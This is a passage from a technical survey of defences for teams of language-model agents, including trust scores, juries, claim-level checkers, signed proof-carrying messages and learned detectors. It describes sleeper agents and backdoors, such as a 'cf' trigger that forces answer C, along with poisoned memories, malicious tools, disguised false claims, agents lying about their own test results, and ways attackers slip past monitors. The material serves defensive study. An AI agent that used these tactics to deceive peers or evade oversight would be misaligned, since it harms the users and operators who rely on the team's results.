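In this defence, the system's owner keeps a trust score for each agent and hides it from that agent. The owner sets the scores in one of two basic ways.

One way to set trust is to have every agent first answer ten warm-up questions whose answers the owner knows. An agent's trust score is its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gives 0.64 and 40% gives 0.16. The scores don't change after that.

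With sparse updates, every agent's score starts at 0.5, and the owner grades a random 20% of the real questions. Each graded answer moves the score part of the way towards 1 if right or 0 if wrong, and the method smooths these changes so that one result has little effect. Under the published settings, an agent that gets its first graded question wrong drops only to 0.46. Four graded errors in a row lower its score to about 0.21, which takes around twenty questions on average.

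Both methods grade the answer an agent gives before it reads the other agents' answers. An attacker therefore can't earn trust by switching to the right answer at the end of a debate, and an honest agent doesn't lose trust if others mislead it.

Each agent receives messages with the sender's trust score attached, and its prompt instructs it to rank its peers by trust and follow the answer with the most trusted support instead of the majority. All links stay in place. The table shows attack success for an attacker that behaves the same way throughout, averaged over both sets of questions and all three positions.

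| Model | No defence | Sparse updates | Warm-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% |

Warm-up questions helped every model. Sparse updates helped four of the five but made MiniMax worse, although the paper describes the decrease as consistent. Part of Ministral's remaining 21% doesn't come from the attacker, since the same measure was 12–14% for that model with no attacker.

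However, this attacker is easy to catch because it defends a wrong answer every time, so ten warm-up questions leave it with almost no trust. An attacker that answers those questions correctly can exploit the fixed scores. Abedini and colleagues also tested a combination of warm-up questions and sparse updates against that kind of attacker.

It is less clear how much the defence harms cooperation. Abedini and colleagues write that trust scores preserve cooperation, but they report only attack success for the defence, not the accuracy of a group without an attacker. There are reasons to expect some loss of accuracy. An honest agent with a true accuracy of 80% will often get seven or nine of ten warm-up questions right, which gives it a trust of 0.49 or 0.81. The other agents then treat this luck as a real difference in reliability for the rest of the run. They also have instructions to ignore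 a majority of less trusted peers, even when that majority is right.

Some evidence on this drawback comes from RAPS, a system presented in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each agent keeps its own scores, and no owner is needed. Every agent has a "watchdog", a language model that judges whether each message the agent receives is useful or faulty. The agent turns these judgements into a beta reputation for each peer, gradually giving older judgements less weight. It can also ask other agents about a peer, but it gives their reports less weight and checks whether they differ too much from its own view. It sends its messages to agents it trusts, so a distrusted agent stops taking part in the work.

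On MMLU, five honest agents scored 88.2% with the reputation scores and 86.9% without them, so the scores did not appear to reduce accuracy in this test. With three adversarial agents among the five, accuracy was 83.0% with the scores and 33.3% without. The adversarial agents had instructions to give misleading reasoning. The test would have been harder if they had lied about their peers' reputations.

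### DynaTrust: audit, isolate and replace

Abedini and colleagues' defence never removes an agent, however low its trust falls. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, do remove agents. Their target is the sleeper agent, which works normally until a particular trigger appears in a task and then starts sending harmful instructions. DynaTrust examines each instruction that one agent sends to another and proceeds as follows:

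1. Every agent starts with a trust score of 1.
2. A small language model, the fast auditor, reads the instruction. If it is confident that the instruction is harmless, the receiving agent carries it out.
3. Otherwise a jury decides. DynaTrust picks other agents whose roles suit the subject and whose trust is high enough. Each juror $j$ gives a risk score between 0 and 1 and a confidence $C_j$. A risk score above a strict threshold, such as 0.85, counts as a vote that the instruction is harmful ($D_j = 1$), and anything lower counts as a vote that it is safe ($D_j = 0$).
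4. DynaTrust weights each vote by the juror's trust $T_j$ times its confidence:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\sum_j D_j\, T_j\, C_j}{\sum_j T_j\, C_j}.$$

5. The verdict, to pass or block the instruction, updates the sender's trust by the beta formula, with a penalty factor that makes an unsafe instruction count for much more than a safe one.
6. If an agent's trust falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts all its links. A fresh copy with the same role takes over its connections but not its memory, which may contain harmful material.

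For example, suppose three jurors have trust scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 and confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. Their votes have weights of 0.81, 0.54 and 0.40. If only the juror with weight 0.54 votes that the instruction is safe, the risk is 1.21/1.75, or about 0.69. A trusted juror therefore has less influence when it is unsure. The strict threshold discards some information, since a juror that puts the risk at 0.8 counts as voting for safety.

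### DynaTrust's results

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on teams of agents that write code. They mixed HumanEval programming tasks with triggers from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, at a ratio of five to one. Some of the coding agents worked normally until a trigger appeared, then inserted harmful instructions or code. The tests covered four frameworks for building agent teams (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev), each with five underlying models.

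DynaTrust blocked an average of 92.4% of the malicious actions, not counting the roughly 7% that the underlying models refused anyway. The lowest rate among the 20 combinations was 85.4%, for AutoGen with DeepSeek-V3. Teams completed 84.9% of the harmless tasks with DynaTrust and 85.4% without a defence. DynaTrust allows an agent some failed checks before isolating it. A stricter version that isolated an agent after one failed check blocked 94.8% of the malicious actions, but teams using it completed only 66.5% of the harmless tasks.

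The main competitor, AgentShield, blocked 48.7%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) now call this system *MAS-Shield*. It keeps no record of agents' past behaviour. It focuses on the best-connected 30% of agents and uses three small models to check their output. If any of the three flags a problem, a panel of stronger models decides by majority vote.

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4% and the defence restored 19.8%, a recovery rate of 92.5%. This is compatible with the 48.7%, which measures blocked actions in coding teams rather than recovered accuracy on questions. But the difference suggests that DynaTrust's test suited AgentShield badly. For instance, a malicious coder outside the best-connected 30% might never come under review.

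Li and colleagues also removed parts of DynaTrust to see what each contributed. The fast auditor alone blocked less than 10% of malicious actions in every combination, and the jury alone blocked about 41% on average. The full system averaged about 80% without trust updates and 92% with them, so past behaviour helped, but most of the protection remained without it.

Isolation can also come late. In one run of 100 turns, a sleeper agent mixed attacks with normal work. Its trust dropped after attacks at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. It fell below 0.3 only at turn 69, although Li and colleagues designed the penalty so that trust could collapse after one serious offence. The jury can block harmful instructions in the meantime, but any that get past the audit do damage and also count as good behaviour.

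### What each response keeps and loses

Reducing an agent's influence is the easiest response to reverse, and it lets a weak agent keep contributing and learning. However, the other agents still read its messages. If the trust scores are in the prompt, protection depends on those agents following an instruction to discount what they read. A small model may do this poorly, which could be one reason Ministral remained the most vulnerable model in Abedini and colleagues' tests.

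Cutting an agent's links stops its messages from arriving, so the receiving agents don't have to discount them. *Monitoring LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Evaluation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts links within a single task, without a long record of each agent's behaviour. A separate language model marks each message as +1 if it influenced the receiver's answer, −1 if the receiver contradicted it and 0 if it had little effect. Agents in the last round score 1 if they agree with the group's answer and −1 otherwise. The method passes these scores back through the messages to every agent that influenced the result, then cuts the outgoing messages of any agent whose score is far from the others'. With five GPT-4o agents on MMLU, accuracy was 89% without an attack, 76% under attack and 86% under attack with the defence.

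This rule flags agents with very low or very high scores, to catch both an attacker that everyone rejects and one that persuades everyone. But an honest agent that persuades a mistaken group of the right answer could also score very high, and cutting its links would silence the group's most useful member.

Isolating an agent can damage the team in other ways. If the agent was the only tester in a software team, nobody tests the code. If it was the hub of a star or in the middle of a chain, the remaining agents can no longer reach one another.

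Replacing an agent keeps the network whole, but the result depends on what the new agent copies from the old one. DynaTrust's copy keeps the old agent's role and discards its memory, including any useful notes on the task. This works if the problem was in the memory or the instructions. If the developer trained the model to misbehave, a copy running on the same model will have the same fault. Likewise, replacing an honest but weak agent produces another weak agent with a clean record.

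*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces an attacker with a duplicate of the agent that looks least suspicious, copying its model, role, memory and tools. This avoids bringing back the faulty model, but a team could lose its only coder and end up with two testers.

None of these responses corrects agents that the attacker has already persuaded. Zhou and colleagues call these infected agents and measured the harm they cause. They let attackers speak for one round, then compared two defences, one that dealt only with the attackers and one that also corrected the infected agents. After three rounds, leaving the infected agents uncorrected raised attack success by 11% for attacks that used false memories and by 30% for attacks that used malicious tools.

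INFA-Guard therefore uses a trained detector to find both attackers and infected agents. It replaces the attackers and has a language model remove the harmful content from the infected agents' replies. An earlier system, G-Safeguard, detects attackers and isolates them. With GPT-4o mini, tool attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time without a defence, 13.1% with G-Safeguard and 2.1% with INFA-Guard. For attacks through memory, the figures were 38.3%, 18.0% and 6.1%. On GSM8K, attacks succeeded 6.7% of the time with either defence. The two systems use different detectors, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from replacing agents instead of isolating them. The correction step also needs a model that can recognise false content in a reply, regardless of the sender's record.

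## Checking the reasoning instead of the agent

A content check needs no history, so it can stop a bad message before any other agent reads it, even on the first task. A reputation record takes time to build and can be misleading. DynaTrust, for example, did not isolate the sleeper agent until turn 69.

A content check also doesn't depend on a stable identity. An attacker that returns under a new name gets a clean record, but the check would still reject its claim that 6 × 6 = 42.25. A poor record doesn't count against a good argument either. If the least reliable agent in the group were the only one to point out that 6.5 × 6.5 = 42.25, a vote weighted by past accuracy would largely ignore it, while a content check would accept its argument. The same check would reject the claim that 6 × 6 = 42.25 even if it came from the most trusted agent.

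Perhaps the best reason to check content is that honest agents pass on errors too. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a move to a new data source in the first agent's instructions in six existing multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some teams included a reviewer or a tester. The agents that spread the error were honest, so there would have been no reason in their records to distrust them. Catching such an error early also limits how much work is based on it. When Xie and colleagues corrected it at step 2 of a workflow, the agents had produced one round of work based on it, compared with an average of 3.9 rounds by step 6.

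### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Huang and colleagues, who measured how much one faulty agent harms different team structures, also proposed two early content checks in 2024. The Challenger lets each agent question the results it receives from others. The Inspector is an extra agent that reads the messages between members and corrects them. In both, a language model decides what counts as an error.

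*PeerGuard* has agents look for something more specific, a mismatch between a peer's reasoning and its final answer. The backdoor in its experiments was an instruction hidden in an agent's prompt. Whenever the letters "cf" appeared in a multiple-choice question, the agent had to choose option C. Otherwise it answered normally. On questions with a different right answer, the trigger made compromised agents choose C at least 92% of the time. But the instruction fixed only the answer, so an agent could reason its way to the right option and then print C anyway. The defence uses this in three rounds:

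1. Each agent answers alone, following a template. It restates the question, assesses every option, draws a conclusion and gives its answer.
2. Each agent reads the other's response, agrees or disagrees with it, and looks for a contradiction between the reasoning and the answer.
3. Each agent revises its own answer in the light of the other's comments.

In one example, two compromised agents were asked which force keeps the planets in orbit around the Sun. Each explained that gravity, option A, was responsible and that the other forces were not, then answered C, electrical force. In the second round, each pointed out the other's contradiction. A compromised agent can therefore still be a useful checker, at least if the backdoor affects its answers but not its reviews.

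The experiments used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The agents caught 77–97% of the answers to triggered questions and wrongly flagged fewer than 9% of the answers to clean ones. Without the template, they caught only 39–77% when told just to think step by step, and 12–49% when given automatically generated examples of reasoning. The template probably helps because an agent that has to assess every option gives its peer more reasoning to compare with the answer. The method makes the reasoning longer and adds one review by each agent.

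However, these tests covered only pairs of agents and one kind of backdoor. The attacker in the square-root example would pass this check, because its reasoning leads to 6 and it answers 6. To catch it, a checker has to examine the claims in the reasoning.

### Checking each claim separately

Xie and colleagues put a checker between the agents that intercepts every message. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini splits the message into single claims.
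2. A small model, which judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, compares each claim with those that the system has already confirmed. It marks the claim green if they imply it, red if they contradict it, and yellow if they do neither.
3. Depending on the settings, the system looks up yellow claims in a knowledge base, and GPT-4o mini decides whether the evidence supports them.
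4. If a claim is red, the message goes back to its sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, the system removes the claims that are still red and delivers the rest.

The system stores all this in a lineage graph, which records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. It treats only confirmed claims and evidence from designated tools as trusted. Repetition doesn't make a claim more trusted, even when five agents copy the same mistake.

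Xie and colleagues also give a model of how an error spreads, similar to models of epidemics. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ relies on the error in round $t$. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \big(1-s_i(t)\big)\Big[1-\prod_j \big(1-\beta\, s_j(t)\big)\Big],$$

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. The constant $\beta$ is the probability that an affected agent passes the error to a given reader in one round, and $\delta$ is the probability that an agent drops the error in one round. While few agents have the error, it spreads if

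$$\beta\rho > \delta.$$

Here $\rho$, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links, measures how densely the network connects its agents. It equals 4 in a complete network of five agents.

For decentralised networks, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ = 0.37 and $\delta$ = 0.025. With those values and five agents, $\beta\rho$ is 1.48, about 60 times $\delta$. A defence that only blocked messages would have to lower $\beta$ by more than 98% to stop the spread. Agents rarely drop the error by themselves, so a defence should also correct those that already rely on it. Returning a message with evidence against its claims can correct these agents.

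The checker has three modes. Speed mode forwards yellow claims with a warning that they are uncertain. Balanced mode looks up only those from agents with a central role, such as the one that writes the summary, and Strict mode looks up every yellow claim. Xie and colleagues tested each mode by inserting one false claim at the start of a task. They either stated the claim plainly or disguised it as a company policy or an urgent security fix. Without a defence, the disguised claims reached the final result in 77–100% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

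The table gives averages over three frameworks. Time and tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) are measured per usable result without the error.

| Defence | Error kept out of the result | Usable result without the error | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
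| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

AGrail kept the error out of most results, but largely because the teams finished few tasks, which is why the middle column matters. Asking agents to review their own messages worked against the plain claim, but kept the error out in at most 19% of runs with the disguised claims.

Strict uses nearly three times as many tokens as Speed and keeps the error out more often, by five percentage points on average. The gain was much larger in the weakest case, the LangGraph framework with the false claim disguised as company policy, where Speed kept the error out in 58% of runs and Strict in 85%.

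The defence depended on blocking messages and sending them back. When Xie and colleagues left out that step, the system kept the error out in only 3% of runs, compared with 2% with no defence. When they kept the step but checked whole messages instead of single claims, the system kept the error out in 40% of runs.

These results depend on what the checker can look up. Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base themselves, and in a new setting many claims may have no entry. If the checker mistakenly confirms a false claim, it could also keep marking true claims red for contradicting it.

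Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, don't keep a store of confirmed claims. In their system, STAR, a language model reads each reply after every round and marks each sentence right or wrong. It also gives its confidence and writes a correction for every wrong sentence. STAR then adds up the confidence scores of the wrong sentences to get a suspicion score for agent $i$:

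$$\Omega_i = \sum_m \mathbf{1}[z_{i,m}=0]\;\rho_{i,m}.$$

Here $z_{i,m}$ is 0 if sentence $m$ is wrong and 1 if it is right, and $\rho_{i,m}$ is the verifier's confidence. Two wrong sentences with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 1.3. If the score passes a threshold, the other agents receive the reply with the corrections added, and the final vote leaves out the sender. The sum isn't divided by the number of sentences, so a long reply has more chances to pass the threshold than a short one.

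Luo and colleagues tested teams of five agents, two of them malicious. The attackers worked either separately or together. When they worked together, each read its ally's last message before deciding whether to support it or try a new argument. Averaged over three sets of questions, three models and both kinds of attack, STAR raised accuracy from 33.0% to 69.8% and used 2.03 times as many tokens as an undefended team. Challenger and Inspector together raised accuracy by 12.5 points and used 1.40 times as many tokens. ARGUS, which also adds a reviewer, raised accuracy by 15.5 points but used 7.66 times as many tokens.

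Most of STAR's gain came from correcting what the other agents read. Average accuracy was 63.8% with corrections but no exclusion from the vote, and 45.0% with exclusion but no corrections. This fits the square-root example, where removing the attacker's vote came too late.

Some of the gain may arise because STAR in effect adds an honest solver to the team, since a verifier that can write the correct version of a false claim has often solved the question. The verifier's confidence can also be unreliable. In one example, the question was why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The right answer was "concert", and the attacker argued for "building". The verifier accepted the attacker's two supporting sentences with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. It marked the conclusion wrong, but with a confidence of only 0.40. Luo and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident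 when they confirm a statement and underconfident when they reject one.

G-Safeguard identifies and isolates suspected attackers without checking whether their reasoning is correct. It turns the text of each message into a vector and treats the team as a graph, with agents as nodes and their communication as links. A neural network trained on examples of attacks then labels each agent normal or suspicious, using its own text and its neighbours'. G-Safeguard needs no language model to read the messages, but an attacker that writes like an honest agent may evade it. In Luo and colleagues' tests it gained 24.9 points on average, less than STAR, but it beat STAR in three of the six tests on LogiQA, a set of logic questions. One possible reason is that STAR's verifier judges whether each sentence is factually correct, so it can miss a bad inference made up entirely of true sentences.

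### Valid steps from a false premise

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, give an example of an invalid step. A team of agents checks a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. The first number is $2k$ for some integer $k$.
2. The second number is $2j$ for some integer $j$.
3. Their sum is $2k + 2j = 2(k+j+1)$.
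4. Since $k+j+1$ is an integer, the sum is even.

The third step is wrong because $2k+2j$ equals $2(k+j)$. The fourth step follows from it, and the statement to be proved is true, so a check of the final statement would miss the mistake.

The team can locate the mistake by testing groups of steps, using only the information in the proof. If a test of steps 1 to 3 fails, at least one of them is wrong. If a test of steps 1 and 2 passes, both are right, so the mistake must be in step 3. A failed test identifies the bad step only when all the other steps in the group are already known to be right.

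A false premise is harder to find. Suppose that a customer-service agent sends this argument to the agent that makes payments:

1. The company refunds orders up to 60 days after delivery.
2. Order 81 arrived 45 days ago.
3. 45 is less than 60.
4. Order 81 therefore qualifies for a refund.

Each inference is correct, but the company's real limit is 30 days, and nothing in the message shows this. PeerGuard's check would find no contradiction, because the answer matches the reasoning. STAR's verifier would probably accept the first line too, because many shops do allow 60 days and a general-purpose model has no information about this company's limit. The lineage graph would mark that line red only if the system had already confirmed the 30-day limit. Otherwise it would be yellow, and in Speed mode the payments agent would receive it with a warning.

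To reject the refund reliably, a checker needs the company's current policy from a source that the sender can't edit. It can then compare the 45 days since delivery with the 30-day limit. If the policy did allow 60 days, the checker would also need the delivery date from the order database, since the sender could have made up the date. A better reasoner without access to these records would be no more likely to catch the error.

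Reliable evidence can also become out of date while an agent is using it. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June and starts booking a flight. A few seconds later, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent still books the 14th, even though its reasoning is sound and its premise was true when it read the record. The system can prevent this by locking the record until the agent has finished, or by checking just before booking that the record hasn't changed. In Khan's experiments, checking for changes increased token use by about 8% on one workload and by no measurable amount on the others. Locking multiplied costs by up to 1.6 with one model and 2.3 with another.

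### Evidence that the sender cannot write

If outside evidence is what the receiver needs, the sender can be required to attach it. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, proposes a protocol for this called Proof-Carrying Messages. In the main example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81. It claims that a person named Alice approved refunds of up to $200 for the order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the company's server. A digital signature from the agent would prove only that the agent made these claims. PCM therefore uses records that the agent can't write:

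1. The agent's tool calls go through a separate service, the signer, which holds the keys and keeps a log. For important calls, another trusted program runs the tool and reports the result.
2. The agent attaches the log records that support its claims, and the signer signs the whole message.
3. The receiver checks the signatures and records, without contacting anyone, and marks each claim proven, unproven or failed. The agent's own report of what happened never counts as proof.

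The log is a Merkle tree. The signer computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of every record, then combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and signs that one. Changing any record would change the final hash. To prove that a record belongs to a log of $n$ records, the sender needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ other hashes, which is 20 for a million records.

The protocol covers only four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved an action, that the agent connected to a particular server, and that it wrote a particular file. The rules for each are strict. For instance, PCM rejects any claim based on a test command that ends with an instruction to report success whatever happens, even if the log shows that the command ran.

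Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs, of which 712 contained lies. The receiver rejected 626 of the lies and marked 76 as unproven, meaning it should not treat them as fact. It accepted the other ten (1.4%), while a receiver that checked only the signature accepted 643. In five of the ten lies that the first receiver accepted, the sender cited a test that had passed before a code change made it fail. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten. In all ten, as with the flight booking, the evidence was genuine but out of date.

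Of 83 honest messages, the receiver accepted 69, marked 12 as unproven and rejected two. Checking a message took about a millisecond. A message with one claim was 4.2–6.1 kilobytes, roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof, and the sender had to wait about a second for the log to catch up. The larger burden is probably the signer, which someone has to run and everyone has to trust.

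The error rate is low partly because Ghosh, who built both the protocol and the benchmark, tightened the rules after a first run in which 23 of 687 lies got through. Some of those lies succeeded because the receiver treated approval of a small refund as approval of a larger one. Ghosh then reran the benchmark with mostly the same messages, so new kinds of lie might get through more than 1.4% of the time.

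A proven claim can also establish less than a reader might assume. In the refund argument, PCM could prove that the agent connected to the server that holds the policy, but not that the policy allows 60 days. A proven test result means that a particular command succeeded, but the tests may have covered nothing important. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik make the same point about automatic checkers in general. Their model counts a claim as correct if it meets the checker's standard, and a program can pass every test in a fixed set and still be wrong.

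PCM also has no rule for checking an argument, or for tracing how a task changed as one agent passed it to the next. Laws, Lazou and colleagues (2026), in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*, address this second problem. In the systems they study, each agent does part of a task and hands the rest to another agent of its choice, so nobody sees the whole process. Their protocol makes every agent sign its message and include a hash of the previous one:

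$$m_i = \big(\dots,\ \text{work done},\ \text{work remaining},\ H(m_{i-1})\big), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{Sign}_i\big(H(m_i)\big).$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\sigma_i$ is the signature of the agent at step $i$. If the third agent altered the first agent's result, the hash in the second agent's message would no longer match, and the next agent in the chain could detect this immediately. These checks take milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the models' running time.

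Signatures show who wrote each result but not whether it is true, so a language model can audit the chain after the task. It reads what each agent received, did, produced and passed on, then names the suspected malicious agent.

Laws and colleagues tested 13 attacks on teams of four GPT-6.1 Sol agents, with 20 tasks and five runs of each. Each agent held information that the others needed. The signature and hash checks caught four of the attacks, such as changing the user's task, but could only narrow the blame to two neighbouring agents. The auditor handled the other nine, naming the right agent in 97% of cases on average and taking about 3.3 seconds per audit.

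The auditor did worst when the attacker passed on a false intermediate result, and was right 83% of the time in those cases. These attacks made the team fail in 46% of the otherwise successful runs in which the attacker took part. The lower score is probably due to the false premise problem too, since the auditor has nothing to compare an agent's statement with if only that agent holds the information.

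A random guess among four agents would be right a quarter of the time, so the auditor found useful evidence in the messages. However, it was told that exactly one agent was malicious and that it had to name someone even if nobody looked guilty. It would therefore accuse an agent even if the whole chain were honest. This makes it useful only once the user has another reason to suspect a problem, and by then the team has usually delivered its answer.

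## Combining the record with a check of the current message

An agent's record is an obvious source of the prior suspicion that Laws and colleagues' auditor needs. Records and content checks also fail in different cases. A record gives no protection the first time a trusted agent lies, and a content check can miss a false premise if nothing in the message reveals it. Some systems therefore use the record to set an agent's starting weight, then let a check of the current message override that weight.

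Probability theory gives this idea an exact form. For an answer that has just gone through a check,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{result})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The first fraction on the right-hand side comes from the record. An agent that was right on 90% of earlier questions starts with odds of 9 to 1. The second fraction comes from the check. If the check flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, and a pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. The table shows the resulting probability that the answer is right.

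| Agent's past accuracy | Answer passes | Answer flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 53% |
| 50% | 82% | 11% |

A weak agent's answer that passes the check is more believable than a strong agent's answer that fails it. The record still matters, because a flagged answer has a 53% chance of being correct if it came from the strong agent and 11% if it came from the weak one. Only a decisive check makes the record irrelevant. If an agent says the square root of 42.25 is 6, multiplying 6 by 6 gives 36. A correct square root can't fail this test, so the odds that 6 is correct fall to zero however good the agent's record is.

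The calculation assumes that past accuracy predicts the present answer, but a malicious agent can choose when to be wrong. It also assumes that the record and the check are independent evidence. If the record only lists the same check's earlier verdicts, any systematic fault in the check counts twice.

### SentinelNet's content scores and blacklist

The credit score in Feng and Pan's SentinelNet comes from a small model, Qwen2.5-3B with extra training. The model takes the question, a summary of the debate so far and a new reply, and outputs a number. A higher number should mean that the reply is more accurate and better argued.

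Feng and Pan trained the model on more than 100,000 pairs of replies, one good and one misleading, from simulated debates with attackers. In one published pair, the agents read a passage about lightning and must pick the false statement. The good reply picks the statement that swimming in a thunderstorm is a good idea. The misleading reply picks the statement that lightning kills about one person a day in the United States, arguing that an average of one death a day doesn't mean somebody dies every day. That argument is correct but irrelevant, since the statement says only "about one person".

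The main training loss compares the two scores:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(c, r^{+}) - R(c, r^{-})\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$ is the context, $r^{+}$ is the good reply, $r^{-}$ is the misleading one, and $R$ is the model's score. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. The loss is 0.13 if the good reply scores two points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Training lowers the loss, so the model learns to score good replies higher than misleading ones. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 1.5 has no fixed meaning and is useful mainly for ranking replies to the same question.

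A second loss has the same form but compares the good reply with a reference answer:

$$L = L_{\text{rank}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(c, r^{+}) - R(c, r^{\text{ref}})\big)\Big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term, which Feng and Pan say keeps good replies in line with the facts. As printed, however, the loss keeps falling as the good reply's score rises above the reference answer's, so it rewards the model for rating the reference lower. A term meant to bring the two scores together would penalise a gap in either direction.

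During a debate, the defence works as follows:

1. Each protected agent scores every reply it receives in the round.
2. It ranks the senders and adds the $k$ lowest to its own blacklist.
3. It discards all replies from blacklisted agents, summarises the others, and uses them to write its next reply.
4. It keeps the blacklist for the next round. The list can grow but never shrink.

The scores reset every round, so only the blacklist persists between rounds, and it is cleared before the next debate. An agent that did well in a hundred earlier debates therefore starts with no more credit than a newcomer. Within a debate, the record overrides the current message, because a blacklisted agent that later finds the right answer can no longer reach the agents that blocked it.

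Feng and Pan write that an agent must score low over several rounds before being permanently isolated, but their published algorithm blacklists it after one round. The algorithm also sets no minimum score that would keep an agent off the blacklist, so it blacklists $k$ agents in the first round even if all of them are honest.

There is no central blacklist, so an agent that one peer has blocked can still talk to others. Feng and Pan present this as protection against a single point of failure. It does help if one detector stops working, but the detectors are copies of one trained model and read nearly the same text, so they will usually make the same mistakes.

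### How much accuracy SentinelNet recovered

Feng and Pan tested groups of five honest and three malicious agents on six datasets. The malicious agents ran on a larger model than the honest ones. The detector's training data came from three of the six attacks (persuasion, manipulation of the network, and interception of messages), so the other three were new to it. The table shows accuracy with SentinelNet in place.

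| Attacks | Gain from round 1 to round 3 | Accuracy in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 16–24 points | 90–94% |
| Not used in training | 9–14 points | 83–88% |
| No attack | – | 97–98% |

For example, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% under persuasion, but only from 74% to 86% under AutoInject, one of the new attacks. Feng and Pan attribute the smaller gains to the new attacks being stronger. But these three attacks were also the only ones missing from the training data, so the detector may be worse at recognising unfamiliar attacks. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) similarly criticise SentinelNet and other outside detectors for learning from fixed families of attacks and needing full retraining when the attack changes.

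According to the paper's summary, accuracy recovers to 95% of its original level. This fits the table's results for the attacks used in training, which work out to 92–97%, but the results for new attacks work out to only 85–91%. The accuracy curves also don't include an undefended group under attack, so they don't show how much accuracy would have changed over the same three rounds without SentinelNet.

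SentinelNet labelled 85.9–92.1% of agents correctly, depending on the dataset, but it mislabelled some honest agents. G-Safeguard labelled 68–73% correctly and AgentSafe 74–79%. AgentSafe is a weak baseline for this test. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, it restricts which agents can see sensitive data and checks their identities, and neither measure would expose a misleading argument from a legitimate agent.

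Scoring the replies added 1.2–1.5 seconds to a debate of 27–30 seconds, an increase of 4.6–5.0%. If every agent scores every other agent, the number of scores grows roughly with the square of the group's size, from 56 a round for eight agents to 380 for twenty.

A chess experiment by Le Mercier and colleagues gives some idea of what a memory of flagged agents adds. Four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro discussed four candidate moves and voted, while one of them, the imposter, argued for a weak move. A separate three-billion-parameter model read the discussion and estimated the probability that each agent was the imposter. In one version, the agents saw these estimates before voting. In the other, the system silently expelled any agent whose estimate was above 50% for the rest of the game. This rule expels no one if all the estimates are 50% or lower, whereas SentinelNet always blocks the lowest scorers.

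The chess engine Stockfish evaluated the final positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The median was +198 without an imposter and −284.5 with one. Showing the estimates raised it to +30.5, and expulsion raised it to +262. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the difference between +262 and +198 may be due to chance. Remembering who misled the group is useful only if that agent is likely to do it again. The expulsion test was easier in this respect, because the imposter was the same agent throughout the game, while in the other tests it could change every turn.

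### Attention scores and a record of flagged messages

SentinelNet keeps no information from one debate to the next. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that scores each message and also keeps a lasting record of each agent. The scores come from attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight different parts of its input. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. The paper reports that misleading messages drew more attention than sound ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and that the pattern across the heads depended on what was wrong with the message.

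They chose six kinds of fault, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation. A message can be factually wrong, inconsistent, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. They then collected more than 20,000 messages, most with exactly one of these faults and the rest with none. The system handles a new message in four steps:

1. Llama reads the message together with the task and the earlier discussion. The system measures how much attention each of the 32 heads gives to the message, averaged over the model's layers.
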